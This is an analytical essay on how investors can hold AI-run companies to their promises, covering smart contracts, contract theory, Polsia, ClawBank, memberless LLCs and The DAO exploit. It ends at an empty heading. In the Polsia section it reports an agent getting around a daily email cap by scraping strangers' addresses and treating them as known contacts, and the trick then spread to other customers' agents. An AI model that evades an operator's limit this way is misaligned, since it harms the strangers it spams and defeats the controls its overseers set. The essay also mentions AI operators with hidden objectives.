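# Whether a company run by AI can bind itself to its investors, and what must enforce its terms outside the blockchain

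## The investor's problem: promises, proof and unknown objectives

An AI-run organisation is a company or fund in which an AI agent makes the day-to-day decisions, regardless of who owns it or signs for it. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that plans tasks, uses outside tools and acts for long stretches without instruction. It can set prices, order stock, answer customers and pay suppliers. The organisation still needs capital to start, which an investor provides in return for a promise of money later.

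A company's promise is a credible commitment if the investor has good reason to expect the company to keep it even when breaking it would be profitable. A commitment device is an arrangement, set up in advance, that prevents a breach, penalizes it, or compensates the other side for it. Companies run by people rely on many of these at once, such as courts, audited accounts, collateral, and directors with careers to protect. Some of them work poorly when software runs the company, which is one reason people are interested in a substitute that runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement.

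The substitute is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. The essay *Smart Contracts* treats the vending machine as a forerunner because the machine carries out the sale and nobody has to trust a shopkeeper. One common use is escrow, in which a third party or a program holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. The early claims for the idea were fairly careful. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, Szabo (1997) wrote of protecting "algorithmically specifiable relationships" from breach, but only to the extent that the specification is complete.

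That qualification matters because most of what a company does happens off-chain, meaning outside the blockchain. Whatever the blockchain itself records and executes is on-chain. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that an on-chain transaction produces the same result on every computer that runs it, and that nobody can reverse it once it is final. If a program pays out on a false report, the final payment therefore cannot be reversed.

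### A vending company with one investor

Suppose a company owns vending machines, and an AI agent, the operator, chooses the products, sets the prices and orders the refills. An investor puts in 100, and the company promises her 30% of sales until she has received 150. Sales are 20 a month, so she is due 6 a month and should have her 150 after 25 months.

Half of the sales revenue goes to a smart contract in digital currency. The other half goes by card into an ordinary account that the operator controls. The smart contract can send the investor 3, which is 30% of the 10 it receives, before the operator touches the money. It has no control over the card account, so the investor gets the other 3 only if the operator reports the card sales truthfully and sends the money. From the enforced half alone, repayment would take 50 months, if the machines last that long.

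Having the code take 60% of whatever passes through it would also yield 6, but only while half the revenue stays on-chain. The operator sets the prices, and a small discount for card customers would shift most of that half off-chain, leaving the code to take 60% of very little. How much of this deal code can enforce therefore depends partly on choices made by the party it should bind.

### What the parties see and what an enforcer can verify

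A fact is verifiable when someone can prove it to an outside enforcer, such as a court or a program. Many facts that both parties can observe are not verifiable. Suppose the investor stands beside a machine for a month and counts the customers. She now knows the sales, but if the operator's records show half as many, her own count is her only evidence against them. Szabo listed observability by the principals and verifiability by adjudicators as separate design problems.

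Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) works out what a contract can look like when only the company knows how well it did and an outsider can find out only through a costly audit. The two sides agree in advance on what the company will pay and which results will trigger an audit. Once the company knows its result, it announces whether an audit will take place. If there is no audit, it can pay any amount the contract allows for an unaudited result, so it pays the smallest. The payment therefore cannot depend on anything only the company knows, and must be the same fixed sum for every unaudited result. For the company to call in the auditor when it should, its payment after an audit plus the cost of the audit must be less than that fixed sum.

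Townsend then shows that, under his assumptions about preferences and costs, the best contract calls for audits only when results are low. This roughly describes debt, where the company pays a fixed amount and opens its books only when it claims it cannot pay. A share in profits needs much more checking because every reported figure changes what the outsider receives. Townsend draws this conclusion for publicly held shares.

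This is awkward for the vending company, whose 30% clause is a share rather than a debt. The operator owes 3 if it reports card sales of 10, but only 1.2 if it reports 4, so if nobody checks, the contract rewards a low report every month. A contract modelled on Townsend's would fix the card-side payment at 3 a month and let the investor inspect the bank's card statements whenever the operator reports a bad month. A false report would then gain nothing, because the inspection would show the true sales and the company would owe the 3 plus the cost of the inspection. The investor would give up her share of any growth in card sales, and the company would have to pay 3 even in middling months.

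Townsend's model assumes that audits reveal the truth without error, which limits how far the investor can trust the rewrite. A bank statement may come close to that standard, but a sales log written by the operator does not. Townsend also finds that random audits can leave both sides better off than a fixed rule about when to audit, and he calls this a major criticism of his own simpler scheme. This suggests that the investor could check the card statements in randomly chosen months and keep some version of the 30% share without paying for an inspection every month.

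Hart and Moore (1998), in *Default and Renegotiation*, instead assume that both sides learn the returns but neither can prove them to a court, so no contract can depend on them. The entrepreneur can divert all the cash, for instance by selling the output cheaply to another firm that he owns, but he cannot divert the physical assets. The workable contract is again a debt, now backed by the investor's right to seize those assets. In the model's last period the entrepreneur pays nothing, whatever he has promised, because the assets are worthless by then and threatening to seize them has no effect. Hart and Moore add in a footnote that an investor has no leverage over an entrepreneur who can divert the assets too. Vending machines can be seized and resold, but an AI-run fund whose only property is a digital wallet, with the key held by the operator, looks close to this case.

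A lender with nothing to seize can still refuse the next loan. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, study investors who commit themselves to stop funding a firm after poor performance. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, later described access to new loans in that model as the "carrot" that induces a firm to report high earnings truthfully, whereas Hart and Moore rely on the threat of liquidation. He illustrates this whole family of models with a cashier who can quietly take a few notes from the till.

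If rivals know that investors will walk away after bad results, they have a reason to cause bad results. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract therefore softens the threat somewhat, though this weakens incentives. A smart contract could make the threat automatic by releasing a second round of funding only if on-chain sales stay above some level. This would remove any doubt that the investor will carry out the threat, but it would also show competitors how far they must push sales down to block the funding.

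Bolton himself warns, however, that real earnings are partly verifiable, that the parties can spend money to make them more so, and that the strict version of the theory is hard to reconcile with the many firms that have no debt. Verifiability is better understood as something the parties can buy in varying amounts, and a contract should rely on the facts that cost least to prove.

Some of what the investor cares about would stay outside the contract even if every fact were easy to prove. *Financial Contracting* (Hart 2001) calls a contract incomplete if it does not lay out all future contingencies. No clause in the vending deal covers an operator that gives stock away to customers who ask for it, or one that moves the machines to an empty building. The usual answer is to agree in advance who will decide what to do when the contract doesn't cover a situation. Hart reports a study of 213 venture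 capital investments in 119 companies in which investors gained full control if the company did badly, sometimes on a trigger such as earnings below a set level. The vending investor could ask for a right to replace the operator, but she would still need a trigger that someone can prove.

### When breaking the promise does not pay

Suppose that the operator can keep 40 of the investor's money by hiding all card sales for a little over thirteen months, and that the machines then wear out, so that later payments never make up the difference. Call this gain from breach G. Let p be the chance that the investor can prove the breach. Let S be a bond, money that the promising side places at risk and loses if someone proves a breach. Let V be the future business that it would lose as well, say the profit on a second round of machines. Breaking the promise brings in G for certain and costs S + V with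 probability p. An operator that compares the two on average will keep the promise when

G ≤ p(S + V)

Here, saying that an AI operator "values" the bond or the future business means only that its conduct changes when they are at risk. The table shows some possibilities, all with G = 40.

| What the operator values | p | S | V | p(S + V) | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bond and future business | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
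| The bond only | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 25 | No |
| The bond only, with a larger bond | 0.5 | 80 | 0 | 40 | Yes, just |
| The bond only, with better proof | 0.8 | 50 | 0 | 40 | Yes, just |
| Neither | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Better proof can substitute for a bigger bond. Raising the chance of proof from 0.5 to 0.8 has the same effect as raising the bond from 50 to 80, and it may well be cheaper. It is strange to ask a company that has just raised 100 to post a bond of 80. If the bond comes out of the investor's own money, only 20 is left for machines.

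The formula slightly understates the effect of V because it applies the same p to both losses. The investor doesn't need proof to refuse the next loan; strong suspicion is enough. The threat to stop funding can therefore work where a court could not. But it works only to the extent that the operator needs more money, and it weakens as the last round approaches, for much the same reason that Hart and Moore's entrepreneur pays nothing in the last period.

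No bond, however large, deters an operator that values neither the bond nor future business. The bond is still worth having because it can compensate the investor. Suppose it covers her loss of 40 whenever she proves the breach, and she can prove it half the time. She then recovers 20 on average. To break even on average, she would need a payout of 80 for each proven breach.

A commitment device can work in three ways. Prevention makes a breach impossible. For example, the smart contract forwards the 3 each month whatever the operator values. Deterrence penalizes the operator for a breach, which helps only if the penalty changes its conduct. Compensation gives the investor money after a breach. It requires proof and a fund to draw on, but does not depend on the operator's motives. Compensation also covers errors. Language models give varying answers to identical inputs, as Algithami notes,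 and a threatened penalty does little to prevent a mistake that nobody chose to make.

### Code in place of courts

Some writers think that smart contracts alone can enforce an AI agent's agreements. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that trust between people rests on things an AI agent lacks. A counterparty cannot shame an agent into compliance, a state cannot imprison it or fine it "in any meaningful way", and nobody can sue it. Xu argues that the smart contract should therefore serve as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". In Xu's example, one agent hires another for a computation and deposits the payment. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money.

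The argument seems right for that example. The job is itself a computation, so a program can check the evidence that it was done. Very little in the vending company is like this. There is no cryptographic proof that the crisps reached the machine, or that the card account took in 10 rather than 4.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, takes the opposite view, that "smart contracts alone are insufficient". Code can enforce an escrow condition, a spending limit or a settlement rule, but it cannot by itself establish whether a supplier delivered anything of value, whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent, or whether an action stayed within the agent's mandate. Gong would put hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved counterparties, as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the agent misbehaves. Questions of judgement would stay off-chain, with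 signed logs and a human to refer them to. Gong also keeps a person or institution legally responsible for what the agent does, so that a court has someone to hold liable.

Gong's argument is stronger for any company that deals in physical goods or ordinary bank accounts. Xu's position also has an internal difficulty. He proposes that agents without assets stake their reputation as collateral, so that damage to an on-chain score becomes the penalty for default. In the condition above, that penalty consists entirely of V. But Xu also writes that machines have no drive of their own for survival or prosperity and that their goals must come from outside. If so, losing its reputation deters an agent only if somebody has given it a goal that the loss would hinder. The scores may also mean little so far. Gong cites research which found that many entries in early on-chain registries of agents were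 placeholders rather than working agents.

Even on Gong's more modest view of code, the vending investor faces three gaps. The most obvious is that code can hold back money that passes through it but cannot control off-chain conduct, such as the stocking of machines, the choice of suppliers or the use of the card account. A smart contract can receive information about these things through an oracle, a service that supplies it with off-chain data, but the investor must then rely on the oracle.

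In an ordinary company, a manager who wants to hide a bad month usually has to get past a bookkeeper, a bank and perhaps an auditor. An AI operator may produce the sales log, the stock count and the monthly letter to investors itself, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence that they are accurate. In the condition, this corresponds to a low p.

The gap with the least precedent is that the investor doesn't know what the operator wants. The economic models above leave the state of the business uncertain, but they assume the entrepreneur's objectives are known. Townsend gives each party a utility that rises with consumption. Hart also lets entrepreneurs care about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the project or the chance to hire friends, and the contract can allow for these because the parties know roughly what they are. An investor in an AI-run company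 can't assume even that much. The operator may have a hidden objective, a goal that shapes a model's conduct and that the model does not disclose, and this goal may have nothing to do with money. The S and V that she writes into the condition are then guesses about what motivates the operator. Twelve full payments made on time are good evidence of how the operator behaves when a breach would gain it 3, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when a breach would gain it 40.

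## Polsia and Manfred: who is bound when software runs the company

An investor who cannot tell what an AI operator's goals are may do better to look for a person, such as a founder with a reputation to lose, a director shareholders can sue, or an owner who signed the bank's forms. Two cases from May 2026 differ greatly in how easy such a person is to find. Polsia, a startup whose AI agents build and run small online businesses, raised $30 million, and its founder credits the software with most of the fundraising. ClawBank, which supplies AI agents with wallets, bank accounts and legal entities, claimed that its agent Manfred had formed a company by itself.

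### The Polsia round

Ben Cera, who also goes by Ben Broca, founded Polsia and is its only employee. He told Fortune (2026) that a user supplies an idea and the agents build the product, fix bugs, run advertisements and answer customers, then email the user a report on each night's work. Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that Cera announced the software also ran Polsia's own data room (the records that prospective investors inspect), briefed investors and answered their questions, while he joined only the final calls. He also provided the signatures, according to Solo Founders' *Solo founder raises $30M at a $250M valuation*.

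People did more of the fundraising than this suggests. Cera told the podcast GTMnow that he launched the AI-led round as a "stunt" to market Polsia, when he still had about $1 million from an earlier round. He let an agent answer his email and put customer numbers on a public dashboard, with a chat window for investors' questions. So many investors wrote that he could not reply to them all. He then met a few in person, most of whom knew his existing investors, and they ran background checks on him. They therefore backed a person they had met and could find again. In the condition G ≤ p(S + V), the future business at risk includes Cera's own career, whatever the software's goals are.

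The agent signed nothing, but its statements could still matter legally. In GTMnow's error-prone transcript, Cera recalls that the agent told investors Polsia was raising at a $2 billion valuation, eight times the final figure. An inflated asking price is ordinary bargaining. A false figure for customer retention would be more serious, because US securities law prohibits materially misleading statements in a sale of shares. Polsia probably could not avoid liability on the grounds that software wrote the statement.

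Polsia is a Delaware corporation, so its investors presumably bought stock. Schneider (2026), in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, describes the round as a Series A at a post-money valuation of $250 million, which includes the new cash. On that basis, $30 million bought 12% of the company. The announcement, as Chowdhry reports it, lists investors such as Sound Ventures and True Ventures but doesn't specify the class of shares or any board seats or veto rights.

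Those terms affect how much investors receive if the company is sold. Series A investors usually buy preferred stock, which typically entitles them to recover their money from a sale before the founder receives anything. If Polsia later sold for $20 million, a 12% stake without that preference would bring in $2.4 million, while preferred stock with a standard preference could bring in the whole $20 million.

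The duties fall on people. Only natural persons can serve as directors of a Delaware corporation, and its directors and officers owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty. Cera can delegate the work to software, but he remains answerable for how he supervises it. These duties do not include a promise to repay investors, who have no claim if Polsia fails without wrongdoing. To recover anything, they would have to prove that someone misled them, broke a term of the investment contract or breached a duty.

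### Figures from one source

Cera gave Polsia's revenue as a run rate of $10 million a year. In *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, he told Warner that he annualizes all revenue from the last 30 days, including one-off purchases. He said that about half of new customers leave in the first month and about half of the rest leave in the second. When Warner asked him to open his Stripe payments account and share the screen, Cera declined and said he would do it on Twitter instead.

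*$30M for AISLOP*, by the anonymous and openly hostile critic NotOnKetamine, broke the figure down using data from Polsia's public dashboard on May 22, 2026. Subscriptions made up $4.6 million of the $9.7 million then shown. Another $1.9 million was money customers had paid in for advertising, and most of the remainder came from one-off purchases. Of the 118,683 companies users had created, 7,437 were active.

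NotOnKetamine goes too far in concluding that Polsia's lasting revenue is roughly zero. It calculates that if 48% of customers leave every month, only 0.04% remain after a year. The arithmetic is right, but Polsia had launched only in December 2025, so nobody had yet observed a customer's twelfth month. Customers who stay past the first few months of a subscription often leave more slowly. The calculation also leaves out new customers. In July, The Currency carried a Wall Street Journal story reporting that Polsia had 10,000 paying customers and was on track for $10 million in revenue for the year.

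Some of the numbers are consistent with each other. At Polsia's basic price of $49 a month, 7,437 subscribers would pay about $4.4 million a year, close to the $4.6 million. But the subscriber count and the $4.6 million both come from Polsia's dashboard, and the critic's case against the company relies on the dashboard too. Independent evidence would have to come from Stripe or the banks. The investors may have seen such records privately, but outsiders have only the company's own figures for its revenue.

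Polsia also has a revenue claim of its own, and it has run into the same problem as the vending company. On top of the subscription, it charged users about 20% of their businesses' revenue. Polsia told a user on Product Hunt, a site where startups present new products, that this share applies only when a business makes money through Stripe Connect, a service that lets a platform take a cut of payments passing through it. One customer, who runs a marketplace for laundry services, could not afford 20% on his thin margins, so he connected his own Stripe account. His payments then stopped passing through Polsia's code, which could no longer take 20% of them. Cera allowed this, and told GTMnow that he was thinking of charging something like 2% instead.

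A limit on the agents' conduct failed in much the same way. Cera told Warner that he had capped outreach at two emails a day. A user asked for a way around the cap, and an agent worked out that messages to known contacts were exempt. It collected strangers' addresses from the internet, added them to the contact list and emailed them as existing contacts. The agents shared a library of saved skills, so the trick spread to other customers' companies until Cera deleted the shared memory. If he had promised an investor that Polsia would send no spam, his agents would have broken the promise without him deciding to.

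### Feltsense and Naïve

Polsia tells its users that they own what its agents build for them. Feltsense (2026), a San Francisco startup that announced $5.1 million in seed funding, uses "agentic founders" to find ideas, build products and win customers, but keeps ownership of the resulting companies itself. The agents can still raise outside capital in exchange for equity stakes. Feltsense hopes to run tens of thousands of these agents.

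Feltsense's announcement does not specify what the buyer of a stake would receive. The word "equity" suggests shares with a vote and a claim on profits, which a buyer of tokens in an AI-run fund may lack. But if an agent sold 20% of its company for $50,000, Feltsense would still hold 80% and could outvote the buyer on everything, including whether to pay a dividend. It could also have the company buy computing power or services from another Feltsense company at a high price. This is close to the diversion in Hart and Moore's model, and a parent with thousands of companies would have many chances to do it.

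The buyer's protection would depend on the company's legal form. A controlling shareholder of a Delaware corporation generally owes duties to the minority, but the operating agreement of a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) can waive most of them. The buyer would therefore want an agreement that bans dealings with sister companies, or at least gives a right to inspect them. Feltsense itself would need to sign the agreement, because it holds the votes and a promise from the agent alone would not bind it.

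Naïve, which raised $28.5 million in August, sells developers the infrastructure for an agent to set up and run a business, including forming a US LLC. SiliconANGLE's *Naïve bags $28.5M in funding to automate the creation and day-to-day running* (2026) explains that the human owner must still complete identity checks on themselves and the business and make any required payments. The owner can also restrict what the agents do, set their budgets and choose which actions need human approval.

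These controls help the owner by preventing some breaches by the agent. They do much less for an investor, because the owner who set a budget can presumably raise it the next day. To rely on the budget, the investor would need a contract that forbids the owner to change it without the investor's consent, and preferably a technical lock that also requires the investor's approval.

### Manfred's company and the people behind it

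ClawBank makes a stronger claim for Manfred. The crypto news outlet Unchained, citing a CoinDesk report from May, says the agent formed a US company, obtained an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and held a crypto wallet and a federally insured bank account. ClawBank called this the first such filing that an AI had completed autonomously. The deposit insurance protects the company's money if the bank fails, but it gives investors no claim on the company.

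Whoever fills in the forms does not necessarily answer for the company afterwards. An applicant for an employer identification number must ordinarily name a "responsible party", an individual who controls the entity. US banks must also identify people behind a company that opens an account, which fits with Naïve leaving the checks to the owner. So the IRS and the bank probably have at least one person's name on record. Unchained names Justice Conder as ClawBank's founder, but does not identify who owns Manfred's company or who is responsible for it.

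An investor would need that name, but it might not help her much. The owners of an LLC are not liable for its debts merely because they own it, and being named on a tax form does not make someone the guarantor of a loan. If the investor wants a person to be liable when the company breaks its promise, she has to ask for a personal guarantee and check that the guarantor can pay.

### A company with no members at all

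A US company might not need an owner. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, argues that existing LLC law lets software run a company with no members. His approach would not require new legislation like Delaware's bill for companies managed by AI.

One person first forms an ordinary LLC and writes an operating agreement that gives a program's output authority over the company's decisions. An operating agreement can attach legal consequences to a program's output, much as some agreements already pay business owners according to formulas that software calculates. The founder then leaves, so the LLC has no members and nobody can amend the agreement.

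Companies without members normally dissolve. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, the basis for more than twenty states' laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But Bayern points out that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute gives an LLC 180 days after its last member leaves, or whatever other period the operating agreement sets. An LLC that continues without members can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

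Bayern reports that lawyers who hear this tend to reply that a court would call the result absurd, or would find that legislators never meant to give software such powers. He answers that legislators are moving towards accepting software, and cites Vermont's statute for LLCs that use blockchain technology in their governance. He also questions who would bring the challenge. A woman who sells her house to an LLC operated by a robot has her money, and it is hard to see why she should get the house back too. Any rule against such companies would also have to distinguish them from nearly identical ones, such as an LLC whose single member has agreed by contract never to change the software's instructions. And a ban in one state might achieve little, because states generally let the law of the state where a company was formed govern its internal affairs.

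The line-drawing argument seems the most persuasive. A single passive owner gives the software nearly as much freedom as no owner, and nobody doubts that single-member LLCs are legal. The argument about the house is weaker when applied to investors. The seller has been paid and has no loss, but an investor whose payments stop has a loss and a good reason to ask a court to examine the operating agreement. Bayern's claim also covers only systems whose output or state someone can prove in court. If the software's records are incomplete, the investor may be unable to show what the company decided, let alone that the decision broke its promise.

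A company without members also limits what an investor can buy. If she becomes a member, the company is no longer memberless, and she has whatever powers the agreement gives her. To keep it memberless, she would have to hold a loan, a revenue contract or some other claim that doesn't make her a member. She could sue on that claim, but no owner would lose their reputation or investment if the company defaulted.

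### Two agents and a logo

In July 2026, ClawBank and Shodai, a company that turns agreements into software, announced that two incorporated AI agents had made a contract with each other. Conder denies that it was a scripted demonstration. Unchained quotes him as saying that he gave the agents one goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and that they chose a logo.

The agents negotiated the scope, price, deadlines and acceptance terms, settled on a single milestone, and signed the legal document through a standard e-signature service. Under the US E-Sign Act of 2000, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect merely because software agents formed it, provided that their actions are legally attributable to whoever the contract would bind. Incorporation helps because it gives the contract a legal party on each side. The agents then linked the signed document to a smart contract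 on Shodai's system. The system represents an agreement as a set of states, such as work pending or milestone met, and moves from one to the next when it receives the right input.

The companies present this as a test of whether agents can act as commercial counterparties. It tested the paperwork and the connection between the parts, but it showed little about commitment, because ClawBank supplied both agents and the stakes were apparently small. An agent whose only goal is to complete a transaction also has little reason to hold out for good terms or to break the deal afterwards.

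ClawBank and Shodai describe the agreement as a Ricardian contract, an idea Ian Grigg introduced in 1996 as part of the Ricardo payment system. A Ricardian contract combines legal prose that a court can read with data that a program can read. In Grigg's design, the party making the promise signs the document, and a cryptographic hash ties it to later transactions. The hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one comma produces a different code. If every payment record carries the hash, neither side can later pass off an altered document as the original.

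Szabo's smart contract focuses on carrying out an agreement, whereas Grigg's Ricardian contract mainly makes the agreed wording easy to prove. An investor in the vending company could use a Ricardian contract to show that the operator had promised 30% of all sales, not just on-chain sales, but she would still have to prove how much the company sold by card.

*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for agents that trade data and creative work. The selling agent proposes licence terms, the two may bargain, and the buyer accepts by creating a permanent token on a blockchain that records the terms. The terms can specify a governing law, a procedure for disputes, and which provisions the blockchain enforces and which need off-chain institutions. In the paper's simplified sample code, the seller's agent checks the licence token against the blockchain but accepts the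 buyer's own message as confirmation of payment. Adding a check for on-chain payments would be easy, but verifying anything that happens off the blockchain would be much harder. The paper also claims that the legal wrapper creates "legal personhood for agents", which seems too strong, because a court still needs a person or company that the licence terms bind.

### When the prose and the code disagree

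Suppose the prose terms of a logo deal require an original design, and the code releases the payment of 100 as soon as the buyer's agent marks the milestone complete. The seller delivers a copy of another company's logo, the buyer's agent fails to notice, and the code releases the payment. The code has worked as written, but the seller has broken the contract. A hash can prove which prose and code the parties agreed to, but not which should prevail if they conflict.

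The parties can settle that with a clause saying whether the prose or the code prevails. If the prose prevails, a court can order the seller to return the 100, but the blockchain will not reverse the payment, so the buyer depends on the seller still having money. If the code prevails, the buyer may have given up the claim to an original design, and any bug in the program becomes part of the contract. Without such a clause, a court would have to work out what the parties meant, which is difficult when both negotiators were language models.

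An investor is usually better off letting the prose prevail and delaying large payments long enough for someone to object. In the logo deal, the code could hold the 100 for ten days and let a named arbitrator stop the transfer. The seller would wait longer for the money and both sides would have to trust the arbitrator, but a dispute would begin while the money was still in escrow.

The opposite failure is just as possible. The seller's work may be good, but the buyer's agent may never mark the milestone complete, perhaps because it has crashed or its owner has stopped paying for it. A program that waits for this one input could then hold the money indefinitely. Releasing the payment after a deadline unless the buyer objects would solve the problem, but it would favour a dishonest seller whenever the buyer isn't watching.

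### What a court could seize

Suppose the vending company has hidden card sales, the investor wins a judgment for 40, and the machines are now worthless. The company has 15 in its bank account and 25 in a digital wallet. The court can order the bank to hand over the 15, and the bank will almost certainly comply. The card account is the easiest part of the business for a court to reach, although the smart contract could not reach it.

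The wallet is harder because whoever holds its secret key controls it. If an exchange or another custodian holds the key, a court with authority over that custodian can treat it much like the bank. If the owner holds the key, the court can order a transfer and punish a refusal with fines or jail, but only if it can find the owner. Some digital currencies also have an issuer that can freeze coins at a particular address. If only the software can sign and no issuer can freeze the coins, the court has nobody to order, and the investor recovers 15 of her 40.

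An operator can also empty a wallet in minutes, while her lawsuit takes months. Anyone can follow the coins on a public blockchain, but that helps her recover them only if they reach a place where a court can act. A court may freeze assets early in a case, but a freeze, like the final order, works only if somebody obeys it.

A plaintiff could collect from Polsia more easily than from a company of this kind. Cera told Warner that he keeps its cash at Brex and was starting a relationship with Chase, so a plaintiff who won could pursue whatever remained of the $30 million through financial institutions. There might be little else to take. Polsia rents much of its technology from other firms, and its customer base would be hard to sell because half of new subscribers leave within a month. Manfred's company reportedly has both a bank account and a wallet, so an investor could require it to keep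 a minimum balance in the bank and to get her signature for any withdrawal that would take the account below that minimum.

If a company's only asset is a wallet, an investor would have to protect herself before investing. She could release her money in stages, or have the company lock a bond in a separate smart contract that the operator cannot empty. A court might never be able to seize that bond either, so the smart contract would need a way to establish, without a court, that the company had broken its promise.

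## The DAO and ai16z: investors' money governed by code

The founders of The DAO, an investment fund launched in 2016, tried to make courts unnecessary. Investors put more than $150 million into it. The name stands for "decentralized autonomous organization", now the general term for a group that keeps its money in smart contracts and votes on how to spend it. People, not an AI, proposed projects and voted on them, while the code counted the votes and moved the money. That makes The DAO a fairly clean test of terms that code alone enforces. Eight years later ai16z, a fund with an AI persona as its public face, offered a narrower protection in code and was much less clear about who made the decisions.

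### How The DAO raised and spent money

Christoph Jentzsch wrote most of The DAO's code, and he and his colleagues at Slock.it, a German blockchain startup, promoted the fund. The fund ran on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. For 28 days from April 30, 2016, anyone could send ether to The DAO's smart contract and receive tokens. According to DAO Wiki's *Token*, a page from the fund's community, the tokens gave holders votes and control over the fund's digital assets in proportion to their holdings. The tokens carried only the rights that the smart contract gave them and were not shares in any company. By the end of the sale, The DAO held about 11.5 million ether, nearly 14% of all ether in existence.

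A contractor who wanted funding submitted a proposal, and the holders voted on it for at least two weeks. It passed if most of the votes favoured it and turnout met a minimum, which rose from 20% of the tokens for a small payment to about 53% for one that would empty the fund. The code then sent the ether to the contractor, and any profits were also to come back through the code.

Under majority rule, holders with 53% of the tokens could vote to pay the entire fund to themselves. Jentzsch's answer was the "split", which let a holder who disliked a proposal leave before the payment went out and take her share of the ether into a new fund that ran the same code. A holder with 2% of the tokens could leave with 2% of the ether, whatever the majority wanted. Code is well suited to enforcing this right because the tokens, the votes and the ether are all on-chain.

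Some jobs still needed people. Volunteers called curators checked contractors' identities and whether their projects were legal, and the code could pay only addresses the curators had approved.

The DAO's promoters also stated in the terms on the sale website that the code contained the whole agreement, that descriptions of it were merely educational, and that the code controlled if the two conflicted.

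### The flaw in the exit

The DAO never funded a project. In May, researchers published a list of its vulnerabilities and advised investors to hold off until they were fixed. On June 9 Peter Vessenes, the founder of the Blockchain Foundation, described a flaw involving "recursive calls". Developers had proposed fixes by June 14, but the holders still had to approve them. On June 17 someone used this flaw and others to take 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund and worth around $50 million. The directors of an ordinary company could have moved the money to safety the day they heard of the problem, but The DAO had promised that nobody could do that without a vote.

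The attacker exploited the split, the feature meant to protect minority holders. When a holder left, the code first moved her share of the ether to the new fund, then paid her any rewards due, and only then set her token balance to zero. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program that runs as soon as the payment arrives. The attacker's program requested another split when it received the rewards payment. Its balance was not yet zero, so the code moved the same share again and made another rewards payment, which triggered another request. A holder entitled to 100 ether who nested twenty of these requests would extract 2,000 before the code recorded that she had left. Setting the balance to zero before making any payment would have prevented this.

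The stolen ether went into a new fund whose code held it for 28 days. The delay gave the Ethereum community time to argue about what to do, and a group of volunteers time to rescue ether that the attacker hadn't yet taken. On July 20 most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted new software that moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, to a recovery address where the token holders could withdraw it.

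No single user can reverse a final transaction, but if the owners of enough of the network's computers agree, they can adopt rules that assign the balances differently. This is called a hard fork. Some owners refused to make the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

Investors had to claim their money, and some never did. Value the Markets' *The Revival of The DAO* describes a plan to use the unclaimed ether for a security fund while still letting the original holders claim their share.

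### Did the reversal break the promise or keep it?

Opponents of the fork thought it broke the only promise The DAO had made. If the code was the whole agreement, a holder who did only what the code allowed had breached nothing, and some people in the Ethereum community called the attack unethical but valid. On this view, the attacker owned the ether on the same basis as every other holder, and a majority took it away because they disliked the result. Anyone who later relied on a smart contract would have to wonder whether enough people might dislike its outcome to reverse it.

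The case for the fork starts from the investors' understanding that they were buying a right to leave, through the split, with only their own share of the money. Contract law can correct a document that fails to record what both sides intended, and Jentzsch plainly did not intend to allow unlimited withdrawals against one token balance.

The wording supports the opponents. The investors had accepted terms that ranked the code above every description of it, so a description of the split is a weak reason to override the code. A better argument for the reversal is that the priority clause bound investors to terms they could hardly have agreed to knowingly. Even the people who wrote and audited the code had not understood everything it would do, and most of the buyers could not have read it.

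Why the reversal succeeded matters more to a later investor than whether it was right. The DAO held so much of all ether that its loss threatened everyone who used the currency, and the 28-day hold left time to act. If the vending company lost its investor's 100 through the same mistake, nobody would rewrite Ethereum to get it back. The fork compensated The DAO's investors almost completely, but they had no right to a fork and could not have counted on one when they invested.

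### What the investors relied on outside the code

In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published an investigation of The DAO and concluded that its tokens were securities (SEC 2017). The SEC explained that whether securities law applies depends on the economic realities of a sale, not on the technology or wording the seller uses. It took no enforcement action.

The legal test is, roughly, whether people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. If the token holders had really run The DAO through their votes, they could have argued that any profits would come from their own efforts. The SEC thought the holders relied mainly on Slock.it's founders and the curators. The founders had presented themselves as experts, promoted the fund and answered investors' questions online. They had also picked the curators, who controlled which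 proposals came to a vote and in what order, and could halve the required turnout. The holders were numerous, scattered and largely anonymous to one another, so they could not easily organise against either group.

Voting power was fairly concentrated. On May 17, 2016, the hundred largest holders had just over 46% of the tokens, though no single holder had as much as 4%. Fortune (2026) reports that a few large holders also often decide the votes in later organisations of this type, and that investors and founders have soured on the idea. Jake Brukhman, who runs the crypto investment firm CoinFund, wrote that after five years of experiments, governance had turned out to happen almost everywhere except on the blockchain. An investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told him that new founders could still reinvent it.

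The law firm O'Melveny warns that an organisation with no legal personality may be unable to sign contracts with outsiders, open a bank account, hold off-chain assets or limit its members' liability. The DAO's founders set up a Swiss company, DAO.Link, to deal with the conventional legal world. A vending business would need a similar company from its first day, because it has to rent space for its machines and accept card payments.

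### ai16z: an AI persona with human partners

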